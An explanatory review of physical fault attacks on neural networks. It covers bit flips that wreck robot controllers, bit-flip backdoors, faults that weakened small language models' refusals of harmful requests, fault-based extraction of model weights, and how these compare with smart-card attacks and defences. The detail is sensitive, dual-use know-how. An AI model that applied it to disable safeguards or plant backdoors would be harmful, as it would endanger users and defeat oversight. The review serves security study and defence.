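In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the most damaging bits in several larger robot controllers with 8-bit weights. They made all the faults in software. In a simulated robot, three chosen bit flips reduced one controller's success rate from 88% to 0%, while 300 random flips did little harm. The three flips changed each movement only slightly, but the errors accumulated over about 200 movements. In the Jetson experiments, by contrast, the plans that followed a single pulse were correct and undid the damage.

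Attacking controllers that build a plan step by step from random numbers, as SmolVLA does, took about 100 to 300 chosen bit flips. Gao and colleagues applied the equivalent of 100 flips to a controller of this type on a real robot arm, whose task was to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with 14 of 20 without faults and 16 of 20 with random flips.

On the Jetson, a single random block could make a controller of the same type erratic. The number format probably explains much of the difference, because SmolVLA ran with 16-bit floating-point weights instead of integers. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since Gao and colleagues counted failed tasks and not violent movements.

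Bit flips could also give a robot a backdoor. Gao and colleagues tried to create one, but the bit flips also made the robot fail when the trigger was absent. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful backdoor in simulation, triggered by an object in the robot's view.

### Few physical tests, and only on small models

There is little other physical evidence on transformers, the type of network behind language models and most new robot controllers. A partial test on Nvidia's RTX A6000 in *CacheTrap* (2025) indicates that Rowhammer can reach the intermediate values a language model stores for its prompt. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (2025), Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues exposed image-processing transformers on a small Google accelerator to a neutron beam. They were studying accidental errors, not faults whose time and place an attacker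 chooses. The exposure was equivalent to more than 258 billion years of natural neutrons in New York, according to ISIS's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*.

Most other studies inject errors in software. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) warns that changing weights or activations directly does not reflect the characteristics of the GPU. The Jetson simulations also inject errors in software, but they are more credible than a simulation alone because the researchers based them on the 16-byte errors they had seen on the boards and then compared the results with those from real pulses.

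The results come from one preprint, and no independent group has reproduced them. Horvath and colleagues have published their code and videos, which should make replication easier. They informed Nvidia in October 2026, and the company acknowledged the report ten days later.

The models were also very small. The largest language models have hundreds of times as many parameters, and nobody has tested whether a fault of the same size would affect them as much. All the models were public, so the researchers could study a copy before attacking the board. An attacker without the weights would have to find useful faults by trial and error, and the paper doesn't test this. Someone who has the weights can edit a copy, so faults matter mainly when the model is tied to a particular device.

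The boards were developer kits standing in for a locked commercial product. The attacker has to remove the heat sink or enclosure and cool the chip some other way. These steps are hard to reconcile with the paper's scenario of a stranger who needs only brief access to a robot during maintenance. Memory locations also change when the board restarts, so the attacker has to repeat some of the preparation.

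The highest success rates for the language models are the share of requests for which at least one of many attempts worked. Two other language models judged the answers. Many attempts had no effect, and others caused crashes or nonsense. The Thor was harder to attack than the Orin, perhaps partly because it kept overheating and slowing down.

No one has published a comparable test on data-centre hardware. The processors there use different memory, often with error correction, and an outsider would first have to get into the building.

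## Using faults to read out a network's weights

An attacker can use faults to copy a network. Each fault changes the output by an amount that depends on a weight, so the attacker can learn about that weight by comparing the outputs with and without the fault. Of all the fault attacks on neural networks, this one is most like using faults to recover a key from a cryptographic device.

### Flipping the sign of one product

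If a fault reverses the sign of the product of a weight w and an activation a, −wa replaces wa in the neuron's sum, so the sum changes by −2wa. An attacker who knows a and can measure the change can calculate w. For example, if a is 0.5 and the sum changes by −0.4, then −2 × w × 0.5 = −0.4, so w is 0.4.

*SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020), short for "sign bit flip fault", uses this idea against classifiers whose developer retrained only the last layer of a public network. Only that layer's weights and biases are secret, so the attacker can run the public layers on an ordinary computer to find the activations that enter it.

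The device does not output the neuron's sum, but it may output the softmax probabilities. If z is the probability of the neuron's class without the fault and z′ is its probability with the fault, the weight is

w = 1/(2a) × ln[(1/z′ − 1) / (1/z − 1)]

The other classes' scores stay the same and cancel out. In the example, if the class's probability was 50% before the fault, it would be about 40.1% afterwards. The expression in square brackets is then about 1.49, its logarithm is 0.4, and the formula gives 0.4 again. An attacker can recover the bias in the same way, by reversing its sign and setting a to 1 in the formula.

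The attack takes one fault per weight. A ten-class classifier based on ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations entering its last layer, so the attacker needs 20,480 faults. For one based on VGG-16, the attacker needs 250,880. Reversing the sign has no effect when the activation is zero, so the attacker may need several inputs to cover all the weights.

With 64-bit floating-point numbers, the recovered weights were accurate to within 10⁻¹³. In all the networks that Breier and colleagues tested, weights correct to two decimal places were enough to give the same test accuracy as the originals.

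The precision of the outputs matters more. Some microcontroller software rounds probabilities to whole numbers from 0 to 127. If w is 0.02 and a is 0.5, the fault changes a probability of 50% by only half a percentage point, which is less than one step on that scale and may not show. Quantised weights cause another problem. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit two's complement integer changes it by 128, whatever its value, so the attacker would learn only whether the weight was negative.

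Breier and colleagues reversed the signs in software. On a real chip, a Cortex-M3, they measured only the timing, and could identify each layer and each multiplication within a neuron from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker could use these emissions to time the faults, but would still have to flip exactly the sign bit thousands of times.

A physical attack on the output layer followed in 2026, when Mun, Huh and Han used electromagnetic pulses to expose its weights and biases on an 8-bit microcontroller, according to Hommes and colleagues. The attack assumes random bit flips, so it may not need to hit one particular bit. Hommes and colleagues rate the faults' precision as low, meaning the attackers did not control how the data changed.

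### Testing one bit at a time

The safe-error attack needs less precise outputs. Cryptographers use it to recover a key by observing whether a fault changes the result. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) adapted it to networks with 8-bit weights in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, using the bit-set faults that a laser can cause while a microcontroller reads its Flash memory.

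The attacker runs the network on an input, then runs it again while forcing one bit of one weight to 1. If the output scores change, the bit must have been 0. If they stay the same, the bit may have been 1 already, or it may have been 0 and changing it did not affect the scores.

The other bits of the same weight can often settle the matter. Setting a bit that is worth more changes the weight more, so if a small change is visible, a larger one should be too. Suppose the weight is 5, or 00000101:

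| The bit is worth | Weight with the bit set to 1 | Scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | −123 | Change | 0 |
| 64 | 69 | Change | 0 |
| 32 | 37 | Change | 0 |
| 16 | 21 | Change | 0 |
| 8 | 13 | Change | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Stay the same | 1, because even a change of 2 is visible |
| 2 | 7 | Change | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | Stay the same | Unknown |

The attacker now knows that the weight is 4 or 5. The rule can fail, for instance when ReLU hides a large negative change. But in simulations, fewer than 1% of the bits inferred this way were wrong after the attacker had tried a few hundred inputs.

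### Inputs near a decision boundary

An input reveals more about a network's weights when it lies near a decision boundary between classes. The networks in these experiments gave whole-number scores that add up to about 127. For a clear picture, one class gets all 127 points, and a slightly different weight rarely changes that. For an input near a boundary, the points are spread over several classes, and a small change in a weight is more likely to move some of them.

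Hector and colleagues measured the difference in simulation on two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Weight bits in total | Bits revealed by a confident input, on average | Bits revealed by an undecided input, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 109,184 weights | 873,472 | 131 | 8,438 |
| Photographs, 89,440 weights | 715,520 | 1,656 | 55,388 |

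Almost half of the confident inputs revealed nothing at all about the digit network, while every undecided input revealed something about both networks.

An attacker without suitable pictures might try random noise. This worked for the digit network, which gave no clear classification for 90% of the noise images. The photograph network assigned nearly all of them to the same class with full confidence, so Hector and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for that network. It picks a random target, such as scores divided among three classes, and starts with 150 noise images. It keeps most of the images whose scores are closest to the target, makes new ones by swapping halves between images or adding noise, and repeats until an image matches the target. The algorithm needs only the network's scores.

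With 150 of these inputs, the simulated attack recovered 80% of the top bits in the photograph network. With 1,500 it recovered about 90%, and further inputs added little. Across all eight bits of every weight, the attack recovered 47% directly with 5,000 inputs, and the rule about larger changes raised this to 80%. Direct observation can find only zeros, which are roughly half of the bits.

### Training a copy from incomplete weights

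Filling in the missing bits at random gives a poor copy. Even with 90% of the top bits known, the copy of the photograph network was right only 26% of the time, compared with 79% for the original. The attacker therefore trains the copy, using the known bits to limit the range of each weight. If the first two bits of a weight are 0, for example, it must lie between 0 and 63. Training penalises weights that stray from the middle of their range and moves any that leave it back inside. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed.

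Hector and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture and has 8% of the original training data. The table gives the copy's accuracy and how often its answer agreed with the original's, including when the original was wrong:

| Top bits recovered | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: agreement | Digits: accuracy | Digits: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.7% | 64.5% | 66.6% |
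| 70% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| 80% | 69.4% | 77.0% | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| 90% | 75.3% | 85.6% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| Original | 79.4% | 100% | 94.9% | 100% |

The photograph results are stronger evidence that the copy imitates the original. Digit classifiers with accuracies of 93% and 95% must agree on at least 88% of the pictures. For the photograph networks, the accuracies guarantee only 55% agreement, but the copy agreed with the original on 86% of the pictures.

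The copy can also help with other attacks. Adversarial images designed to fool the best copy of the photograph classifier reduced the original's accuracy to 1.8%, almost as low as the 0.4% reached with images designed using full knowledge of the original.

The training method comes from DeepSteal, which used Rowhammer to recover the top bits of weights from a computer's main memory. With 90% of the top bits, its copy of a ResNet-18 was 89.6% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the original. Rowhammer doesn't work on a microcontroller's Flash memory, so Hector and colleagues used bit-set faults instead.

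### Three hours for 620 weights

Hector and colleagues also tried their attack with a real laser, on a Cortex-M3 running the small digit network from the earlier laser experiments by Dumont and colleagues. Using 15 crafted inputs, they recovered 90% of the top bits. They knew the network in advance, and the program sent a signal to time the laser, so the test shows that the faults are precise enough but not that an outsider could carry out the whole attack.

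The attack needs one inference and one fault for each bit and each input:

time = inputs × bits × time per inference

The network has 620 weights, or 4,960 bits, so faulting each bit once for each of 15 inputs requires 74,400 faults. At 150 milliseconds per inference, this takes about three hours. Testing only the top bit of each weight would take about 20 minutes.

The same formula gives a very different result for the photograph network. Testing all 715,520 bits with 1,500 inputs would take more than a billion faults, or about five years at 150 milliseconds each. An attacker could save much of this time by not retesting bits already known, but testing every bit with even one input would take 30 hours. The results for this network come entirely from simulation, where a fault takes almost no time.

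A simple change to the network can make the attack much slower. Hector and colleagues multiplied the activations of one layer by random factors between 0.9 and 1 at each inference, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The scores then vary even without a fault, so the attacker has to average many runs to see the effect of one bit. The researchers estimate that this takes at least 1,000 inferences per input, each with its own fault.

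### A laser against garbled circuits

Some companies may want customers to run a network on their own device without seeing its weights. Garbled circuits make this possible. They are a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Here the company provides the weights and the customer provides a picture.

The company writes the network as a circuit of logic gates. For each wire, it chooses two random numbers called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts the output labels of each gate so that anyone holding one label per input can decrypt exactly one of them. The customer receives the labels for the weights without knowing which bits they represent. The customer gets the labels for the picture through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the customer receives one of two labels without the company learning which. The customer's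 device decrypts one output label at each gate, and the customer can translate only the labels of the final result back into bits.

In *FaultyGarble*, Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues attack the instructions that process these labels. Multiplying two bits is the same as an AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. If the customer enters a 0, the result is 0 whatever the weight w is, so it reveals nothing about w. But if a fault turns the AND into an XOR, the result is w ⊕ 0 = w, and the output contains the weight. In the processor they attacked, the codes for the two operations are 000110 and 000111, so flipping a single bit is enough to change one into the other.

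To read a weight in an earlier layer, the attacker also has to get the value through the ReLU functions that follow. The processor calculates ReLU as (1 − s) × x, where s is 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. A fault that turns the subtraction into an OR makes the first factor always 1, so negative values pass through too. The fault has to flip three bits of the instruction code at once. The later layers also multiply the value by their own weights, but the attacker already knows these from starting at the last layer and working backwards.

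Hashemi and colleagues simulated both faults on a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They used a real laser only for the single bit flip in the last layer, on an FPGA programmed to act as a simple processor.

It is unclear how far the attack applies to other systems. In a standard garbled circuit, XORing two labels does not normally produce a label that the next gate accepts, so the attack appears to depend on how this processor evaluates the gates. Still, it points to a gap in the usual safeguards, which let a customer check some of the circuits to make sure the company built them correctly but give the company no comparable way to check that the customer's hardware evaluates them correctly.

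For a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, Hashemi and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs 100,480 queries, one per weight, and 200,832 faults. In their formula, the number of faults grows with the number of weights and roughly with the square of the number of layers. The counts for deeper networks are less certain. For a network with three layers and 210 weights, the formula gives 1,210 faults, but their table lists 610.

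### Queries and passive measurements

An attacker can also extract a network without faults. The simplest way is to collect its outputs for many inputs and train a copy on them. The copy may do the same job well, but its weights will be different.

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues published a more mathematical method that recovers the weights themselves. As the input to a network with ReLU functions changes gradually, the output follows straight lines that bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds these bends and measures the slopes on either side to work out the size of the weights layer by layer, and then their signs. For the network with 100,480 weights, this takes about three million queries. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), the part that recovers the sizes works in practice only on very shallow networks.

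The garbled-circuit attack needs about a thirtieth as many queries on a network of that size, but it also needs 200,000 laser faults. Ordinary queries require no equipment and cannot crash the device, so the method of Carlini and colleagues is probably easier if the attacker can query the network freely and get precise outputs. Fault attacks become more useful if the network is deep or its internal values are encrypted.

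Passive side channels are the closest alternative for an attacker who holds the device. The attacker records the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while it processes known inputs. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how the recordings should vary, then keeps the value that fits best. Breier and colleagues cite an attack of this kind by Batina and others that recovered a full network with an error of about 0.0025 per weight. The copy would usually be as accurate as the original, since Breier and colleagues found that two correct decimals are enough. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, though, describes several difficulties with the method that arise on a Cortex-M7, a faster microcontroller.

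| Method | What it recovers | Main requirements | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIFF | The last layer | Known earlier layers and precise probabilities | 20,480 faults for ResNet-50 with ten classes, simulated |
| Safe-error attack | Most of the leading bits | Known architecture, scores and some training data | 74,400 laser faults for 620 weights |
| Garbled-circuit attack | All layers | Knowledge of the processor and the program | 200,832 faults for 100,480 weights, calculated |
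| Queries (Carlini and colleagues) | All layers of a shallow network | Precise outputs | About 3 million queries for 100,480 weights |
| Electromagnetic side channel (Batina and others) | All layers, approximately | A probe close to the chip and known inputs | Recordings, but no faults |

The time needed for the safe-error attack grows faster than the size of the network. A network with ten times as many weights has ten times as many bits to test, and each inference takes roughly ten times as long on the same processor, so a full scan takes about a hundred times as long. A language model with a billion 8-bit weights has eight billion bits, and testing each one once would take 38 years even at 150 milliseconds per inference.

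The pay-TV hackers used a glitch to make a card send out its whole memory. An attacker who holds the device may be able to expose all the weights at once by causing a similar fault in its microcontroller's read-out protection.

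## Which parts of the comparison with cryptography hold

Hommes and colleagues trace fault attacks on neural networks to the success of fault attacks on ciphers, and note that attackers now mostly aim to cause wrong answers rather than recover secrets. The physics is the same, since a voltage dip slows an adder whether it is working on a ciphertext or a weighted sum. The two fields differ mainly in what the attacker wants, what an error does and how the attacker uses it.

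### One secret and many assets

Tajik and Ganji argue that cryptographic hardware usually has a single asset worth attacking, the secret key, while an AI device has several: its weights, the network's structure, sometimes the training data, and the correctness of its answers. They conclude that the AI device's security is harder to assess.

Real cryptographic devices are more complicated than this. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) lists passwords, PINs, biometric data and location histories among the data that ordinary embedded computers handle. Even a device built only for cryptography can hold many secrets. Anderson and Kuhn describe a bank's security module, a locked box that checks customers' PINs and holds 12 pairs of master keys. The module used different pairs for different classes of working keys, partly to stop the bank's own programmers from using the module to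 search for PINs. Someone who got the module to accept a key in the wrong class could profit without learning any key.

Conversely, a single key may protect all the assets of an AI device. Most FPGAs load their circuit design from a file on a separate memory chip each time they start. Tajik and Ganji point out that if the design contains a neural network, the network's confidentiality depends on the encryption of that file. An attacker who recovers the key gets both the network's structure and its weights.

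The claim therefore fits ciphers and networks better than the devices that run them. But a stolen key is easier to replace than a stolen network. Kömmerling and Kuhn noted in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999) that a bank can easily revoke a stolen key. The owner of a stolen network cannot make the copy stop working, and training a new network costs far more than generating a new key.

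### A public cipher and a valuable structure

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, only the key of a cryptographic system has to be secret. Tajik and Ganji argue that this principle does not fit neural networks, because a network's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, is itself worth stealing.

But some ciphers are secret too. In the 1990s, the British signals agency GCHQ designed a secret cipher called Red Pike, which the Department of Health wanted to use for medical records. Anderson and Kuhn estimated how hard it would be to reconstruct Red Pike from a chip, using RC5, a published cipher with similar operations, as a stand-in. The attacker makes the chip skip instructions, working backwards from the last one, and compares the outputs. In RC5, skipping the last step changes only one half of the output, which suggests that the cipher processes its data in two halves. Skipping the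 second-to-last step reveals a 32-bit rotation.

They expected to need about as many ciphertexts as Biham and Shamir, who had put the number at 500 for the general structure of an unknown cipher and 10,000 for its S-boxes. Under these conditions, faults can expose the structure of a secret cipher.

Many neural network structures are public, including ResNet-18 and most of the other image classifiers in these experiments. In both the SNIFF and safe-error attacks, the attacker was assumed to know the structure already. Whether to keep a design secret is partly a commercial decision in both fields, but cryptographers have an accepted rule about what must remain secret, while makers of AI devices don't.

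### An exact key and approximate weights

Tajik and Ganji also point out that an attacker needs the exact key to break a cipher, while imprecise weights can produce the same answers as the originals. With AES, one wrong key bit turns the decrypted data into noise. In the extraction experiments, weights correct to two decimal places were enough to give the same test accuracy as the originals.

An almost correct key can still be useful, because the attacker can search for the wrong bits. Anderson and Kuhn examined a bank security module from the late 1980s that was designed to lose its master keys when someone opened the lid and cut the power. When they switched it on again, only 5% to 10% of the bits were wrong. In a 56-bit DES key, that is about three to six errors, and there are only about 37 million ways to change up to six bits. The module used its keys in pairs, which lengthens the search,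 but the check bits in each key help to narrow it.

How accurate a copied network has to be depends on its purpose. The best copy of the photograph classifier in the safe-error experiments was good enough to design adversarial images, but it disagreed with the original on about one picture in seven, so it would be a poor substitute in a product. A bit-flip attack is more demanding, because the attacker needs to know whether each target bit is a 0 or a 1.

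Even so, this difference holds up better than the other two. An attacker can use an approximate copy of a network, but a key is useless until every bit is correct.

### What one error does

An error in one byte of the AES state normally spreads to four bytes within one round and to all 16 within two. It cannot disappear, because each round can be reversed with the key. Different intermediate values must therefore lead to different ciphertexts under the same key, or the receiver could not tell which message to recover.

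Many errors never reach a neural network's output because ReLU, rounding and the final choice of the highest score discard information.

Horvath and colleagues simulated faults in two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B. Each fault replaced one random 16-byte block of weights while the model processed the prompt. With bfloat16 weights, 17% of the faults in Llama and 5% in Gemma garbled nearly all the answers. With 8-bit integer weights, none did. In a random sample of the faults, at most 14% made a model noticeably more willing to answer harmful requests, and in most number formats the share was a few percent or zero.

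Ciphers usually spread errors and neural networks usually absorb them, but there are exceptions on both sides. A DES S-box can absorb an error because four inputs share each output. Differential fault analysis (DFA) works best on errors that have not yet spread, so attackers usually target the last rounds. In a floating-point network, a single NaN can spread to every later result. The difference is clearest between AES and a network with integer weights.

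Fault attacks on ciphers and on neural networks differ in how precise the fault has to be. A random error in one byte is enough for differential fault analysis (DFA) if it occurs in the right round of the cipher. Breier and Hou note that most fault attacks on neural networks assume bit flips at locations the attacker has chosen.

### Seeing the faulty output

An attacker who wants a cryptographic key usually has to see what the device produced after the fault, in order to calculate the key from that output. Seeing the output may not be necessary when the attacker changes a neural network's weights to cause an error, such as making a car drive past a stop sign.

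There are exceptions on both sides. SIFA uses only correct ciphertexts, a safe-error attack needs only to reveal whether the fault changed the output, and skipping a PIN check succeeds as soon as the card accepts the PIN. Using faults to copy a neural network requires the attacker to record its output scores and calculate with them, much as in DFA. Whether the attacker needs the output depends on the aim, which for either kind of device can be to learn a secret or to change what the device does.

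The attacker's aim also determines how reliable the fault must be. Someone stealing a cryptographic key can work in private and keep trying through a thousand device crashes until one attempt gives a useful result. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign has only the seconds when the sign is in view, unless the fault is persistent, and crashing the car's computer could alert the driver.

### Checking the answer

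Anyone with the public key can check an RSA signature, and checking is much faster than signing because the public exponent e is usually small. A neural network's prediction has no such test, so if a network labels a picture "speed limit", no formula can confirm that the picture shows a speed limit sign.

Some cryptographic results are harder to check than a signature. An AES ciphertext looks random whether it is right or wrong, but the device can decrypt it and compare the result with the original message. Anderson and Kuhn proposed a self-test of this kind against attackers who destroy part of a chip with a laser. In a chip damaged this way, decryption no longer undoes encryption. A classifier's output can't be checked like this, because nobody can recover the picture from the label "speed limit".

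The claim also confuses whether a prediction is true with whether the chip calculated it correctly. Fault attacks concern the second question, which has a reference answer in the result of the same calculation on a working chip. A second run can provide that result for a neural network, as it can for AES, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Signatures have the advantage that they can be checked with little computation.

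### Searching before or after the fault

In DFA, the attacker causes an error without knowing exactly what it will be, then searches for the key that explains the outputs. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker first calculates which bits would do the most damage and then tries to flip them.

Both attacks also require the attacker to first search for equipment settings that cause useful faults, as on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. Anderson and Kuhn wrote that attackers had to experiment with each card, because the same glitch could make different chips execute different wrong instructions.

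A precise attack on a network generally starts from the weights. An attacker who doesn't have them cannot calculate in advance which bits to flip and has to look for sensitive places by trial and error. An attacker targeting a cipher doesn't need the secret to plan the attack, which is meant to reveal it. With AES, for example, anyone can work out from the published description which round to disturb.

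### A neural network that computes part of AES

In *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019), Alam, Bag and colleagues tried to use neural networks' tolerance of errors to protect a cipher. They trained networks to carry out one step of AES, which XORs a data byte with a key byte and looks up the result in the S-box. In a first test, they fired a laser at a microcontroller at random moments during the calculation. A network without special training tolerated 87% of the faults.

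Their main design has 8 inputs, one for each bit of the data byte, 128 hidden neurons, and 256 outputs, one for each possible result. The output with the highest score wins. Suppose a fault raises one of the weights leading to a wrong output by δ. If the hidden neuron has the activation h, the score of that output rises by δ × h, so the answer stays correct as long as

δ × h < y_correct − y_wrong

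where the two y values are the scores without the fault. If the correct output scores 40, the wrong one scores 25 and h is 3, any error below 5 is harmless.

Alam and colleagues simulated every possible wrong value of each weight and bias, one at a time, for all 256 inputs. Of the 264,011,776 combinations of wrong value and input, 6,978 gave a wrong result. They then retrained the network with a penalty on large weights and selected a version that met conditions like the one above more often. In that version, 32 combinations gave a wrong result.

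They also built networks of different sizes on an FPGA:

| Design | Wrong results | Clock cycles | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hidden neurons | 0.16% | 1,350 | 9 |
| 32 hidden neurons | 0.04% | 25,576 | 171 |
| 64 hidden neurons | 0.0027% | 49,352 | 349 |
| 128 hidden neurons | 0.000012% | 96,910 | 753 |
| Ordinary S-box table | 100% | 1 | 0.004 |

The 100% figure for the ordinary table exaggerates the networks' advantage, because the networks' percentages cover all combinations of faults and inputs. Counted the same way, a table stored in memory would score about 0.4%, since a wrong entry affects only one of the 256 inputs. The largest network would still do about 30,000 times better.

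It is also very slow. AES with a 16-byte key performs this step 160 times per block, which would take 0.12 seconds if the networks ran one after another. Each network works for only one value of the key byte, so a new key requires different networks.

The design behaves partly like a network and partly like a cipher. It absorbs most errors internally, but if it outputs a wrong byte, the rest of AES spreads the error as usual, and an attacker may be able to use it for DFA. The distinction between exact keys and approximate weights is also less clear here, because an attacker with only a rough copy of the weights could still calculate the exact key byte from one correct output of that copy.

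The simulations assume one wrong weight or bias at a time, so they don't cover a glitch that disturbs several weights or skips a comparison at the end, as in *Precision Strike*. Alam and colleagues report that clock glitches on the FPGA gave results consistent with the simulations, but they give no counts. They did not test attacks such as SIFA, which use correct outputs.

### Will AI devices repeat the history of smart cards?

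Pay-TV hackers were already glitching smart cards when the first theoretical papers on fault attacks appeared, so smart cards are not a clear precedent for attacks on AI devices moving from theory to routine use. Kömmerling and Kuhn report that, from about 1994, attackers reverse-engineered almost every type of smart card processor used in European pay-TV, and that pirates sold cloned cards. The attackers used microscopes and fine needles as well as glitches. In 1996, Anderson and Kuhn concluded in *Tamper Resistance* that "smartcards are broken routinely".

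Card makers then added filters and sensors. According to *A Survey on Fault Attacks*, these had made cards resistant to power glitches by 2004, and attackers had switched to light. For AI devices, researchers have so far been the first to develop attacks. All 18 physical attacks that Hommes and colleagues list come from research papers.

The prediction rests on four premises: attackers hold the device, faults are repeatable, the gain exceeds the cost, and no easier attack exists.

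Attackers hold many AI devices, such as phones, cars and robots, but not the data-centre processors that run the largest models. Holding the device also helps less than it did with pay-TV, where the pirate owned the card and profited from breaking it. The owner of a car has no reason to make it misread stop signs, and a stranger who has one must first get to the car. The comparison holds better for owners who want to copy a neural network or remove a restriction on their own device.

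Repeatability varies with the chip. Once Kömmerling and Kuhn had prepared a non-invasive attack, they could usually repeat it within seconds on another card of the same type. Voltage glitches against a microcontroller in the LATCH experiments were almost as dependable. However, Hommes and colleagues rate the faults as precise and reproducible in only six of the 18 attacks they list. On the Jetson boards, Horvath and colleagues describe a narrow margin between weakening a model's refusals and making it crash or write nonsense.

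The attacker's gain is the most uncertain part of the comparison. Kömmerling and Kuhn warn that a whole pay-TV system can collapse once attackers have broken a few cards, so one success could pay for a lot of work. Stealing one copy of a valuable network could be similarly profitable. But the networks on microcontrollers, where faults are easiest to repeat, are small and often cheap to train, and the most expensive networks run on hardware that outsiders can't reach. An attack that causes a wrong answer benefits the attacker only on the device they disturb.

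Equipment is no longer much of an obstacle. Horvath and colleagues confirmed that a set-up costing less than $1,000 caused faults on the smaller Jetson board, although they used laboratory equipment for their language-model experiments. Breier and Hou mention that a researcher used an electromagnetic injector costing about $3,300 to break hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, where the gain from an attack is easy to calculate. Labour can cost far more than equipment. *Physical Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, mentions a firm that spent half a million dollars on a failed attempt at reverse engineering. The same chapter describes bank terminals that had passed official security evaluations but that anyone could compromise in under a minute with simple tools.

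The premise that no attack is easier than fault injection is false for many AI devices today. Horvath and colleagues point out that if the storage is unprotected, an attacker can replace the model on the disk or log in and edit the weights. If the weights are public, anyone can run an altered copy on their own computer. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can often use a malicious input, such as a sticker on a road sign or a carefully worded prompt, without touching the device.

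Attacks that are easier than fault injection don't always achieve the same result. Running a copy of a robot's model on another computer won't move the robot, and a filter may catch a malicious input. Faults become more attractive as manufacturers block other attacks by encrypting storage, disabling debug ports and accepting only signed software. Smart cards had such protections from early on because their purpose was to keep a secret from the person holding the card.

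Locking a device also gives attackers a familiar target. Horvath and colleagues cite fault attacks that have defeated secure boot on other platforms, and an attacker who gets past secure boot may be able to load any network. If AI devices repeat the history of smart cards, the first routine attacks may well target the keys and checks that protect the network, since those attacks already exist and don't require knowing which weights matter.

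| | Cryptographic device | Device with a neural network | How far they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing faults | Glitches, pulses and lasers, after a search for settings | The same methods, often on more complex chips | Mostly similar |
| Bypassing a check | One skipped instruction can be enough | The same, for example in secure boot | Similar |
| Assets | Keys, often with PINs and other data | Weights, structure, training data and correct answers | Less than Tajik and Ganji suggest |
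| Secrecy of the design | Unnecessary in a good cipher | Sometimes valuable, often absent | Mainly in custom |
| Accuracy of the stolen secret | Exact, after a search for any missing bits | Approximate is often enough | Clearly |
| Effect of one error | Usually spreads over the output | Usually disappears, occasionally ruins the answer | Clearly, but less with floating-point weights |
| Need to see the output | Usual when stealing a key | Usual only when copying the network | Depends on the aim |
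| Checking the result | Cheap for signatures, otherwise a second calculation | A second calculation | Mainly for signatures |
| Search for the secret or target | After the fault, without knowing the key | Before the fault, normally with the weights | Clearly, except when copying a network |
| Easier attacks | Few on a well-designed card | Several on most current devices | Clearly, until makers lock their devices |

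## Which protections carry over from cryptographic devices

A smart card that detects a fault can refuse to answer, which inconveniences the cardholder but protects the key. A robot controller has to keep giving correct answers on time, so detecting a fault helps only if the controller can then repeat the calculation, reload its weights or stop the robot safely. Breier and colleagues expect error-detecting codes and circuits that detect disturbances to carry over directly to neural networks on small devices. Other protections carry over only in part, mostly because their designers aimed to keep a key secret, not to guarantee a correct answer.

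### Repeating the computation

Encrypting every block twice and comparing the results doubles the computing time, although designers can save some of it by repeating only certain rounds.

Running the computation twice and comparing the results also works on a neural network if the fault is transient, because the second run is normally correct. It fails if the fault is persistent. In the invented controller, a changed weight in neuron B produces "go" in both runs, so the results match. The method also fails for a cipher with a damaged S-box.

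An attacker can also disturb the comparison. Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall, in *Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds*, describe earlier work in which one fault corrupted the calculation and another bypassed the check. Adding a second check didn't solve the problem, because three faults were enough to get past both.

Some protections work on individual instructions, and one has been formally proven to prevent harm from skipping any single instruction. *High Precision Fault Injections on the Instruction Cache of ARMv7-M Architectures* (2015) describes faults that skip at least four instructions at once, which the proof does not cover. Most microcontroller attacks on neural networks target the Cortex-M3 and M4, which belong to the same processor family.

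Comparing two runs may help an attacker who wants to copy the network. In a safe-error attack, a device that withholds its answer after a mismatch still reveals that the disturbed bit affected the result. If the device compares exact internal scores, the attacker can also detect changes that rounding would have hidden.

A device that must always answer can run three copies of its computation and take a majority vote, but this triples the amount of computation. Breier and colleagues cite a study that reduced this overhead by adding redundancy only to selected parts of an image classifier, which improved the classifier's fault tolerance by about 96%. However, the study simulated random bit flips, and an attacker who knew which parts lacked redundancy would target those.

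DeepDyve uses small neural networks to check the main network's answers. A small network will sometimes disagree with the main one even when no fault has occurred. If the main network is right on 95% of inputs and the small one on 90%, they must disagree on at least 5%, and the device needs some way to settle each disagreement.

### Verifying an RSA signature

An RSA device can check its own signature with the public key before releasing it. With the usual public exponent, 65,537, the check takes 17 multiplications. Signing with a 2048-bit key, when the computation is split into two halves, takes the equivalent of roughly 770 such multiplications, so the check adds about 2% to the computation.

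Even so, when Weimer reviewed the source code of 11 free RSA implementations in 2015, six had no such check and a seventh had it turned off by default. Java's standard implementation added one in response to his research.

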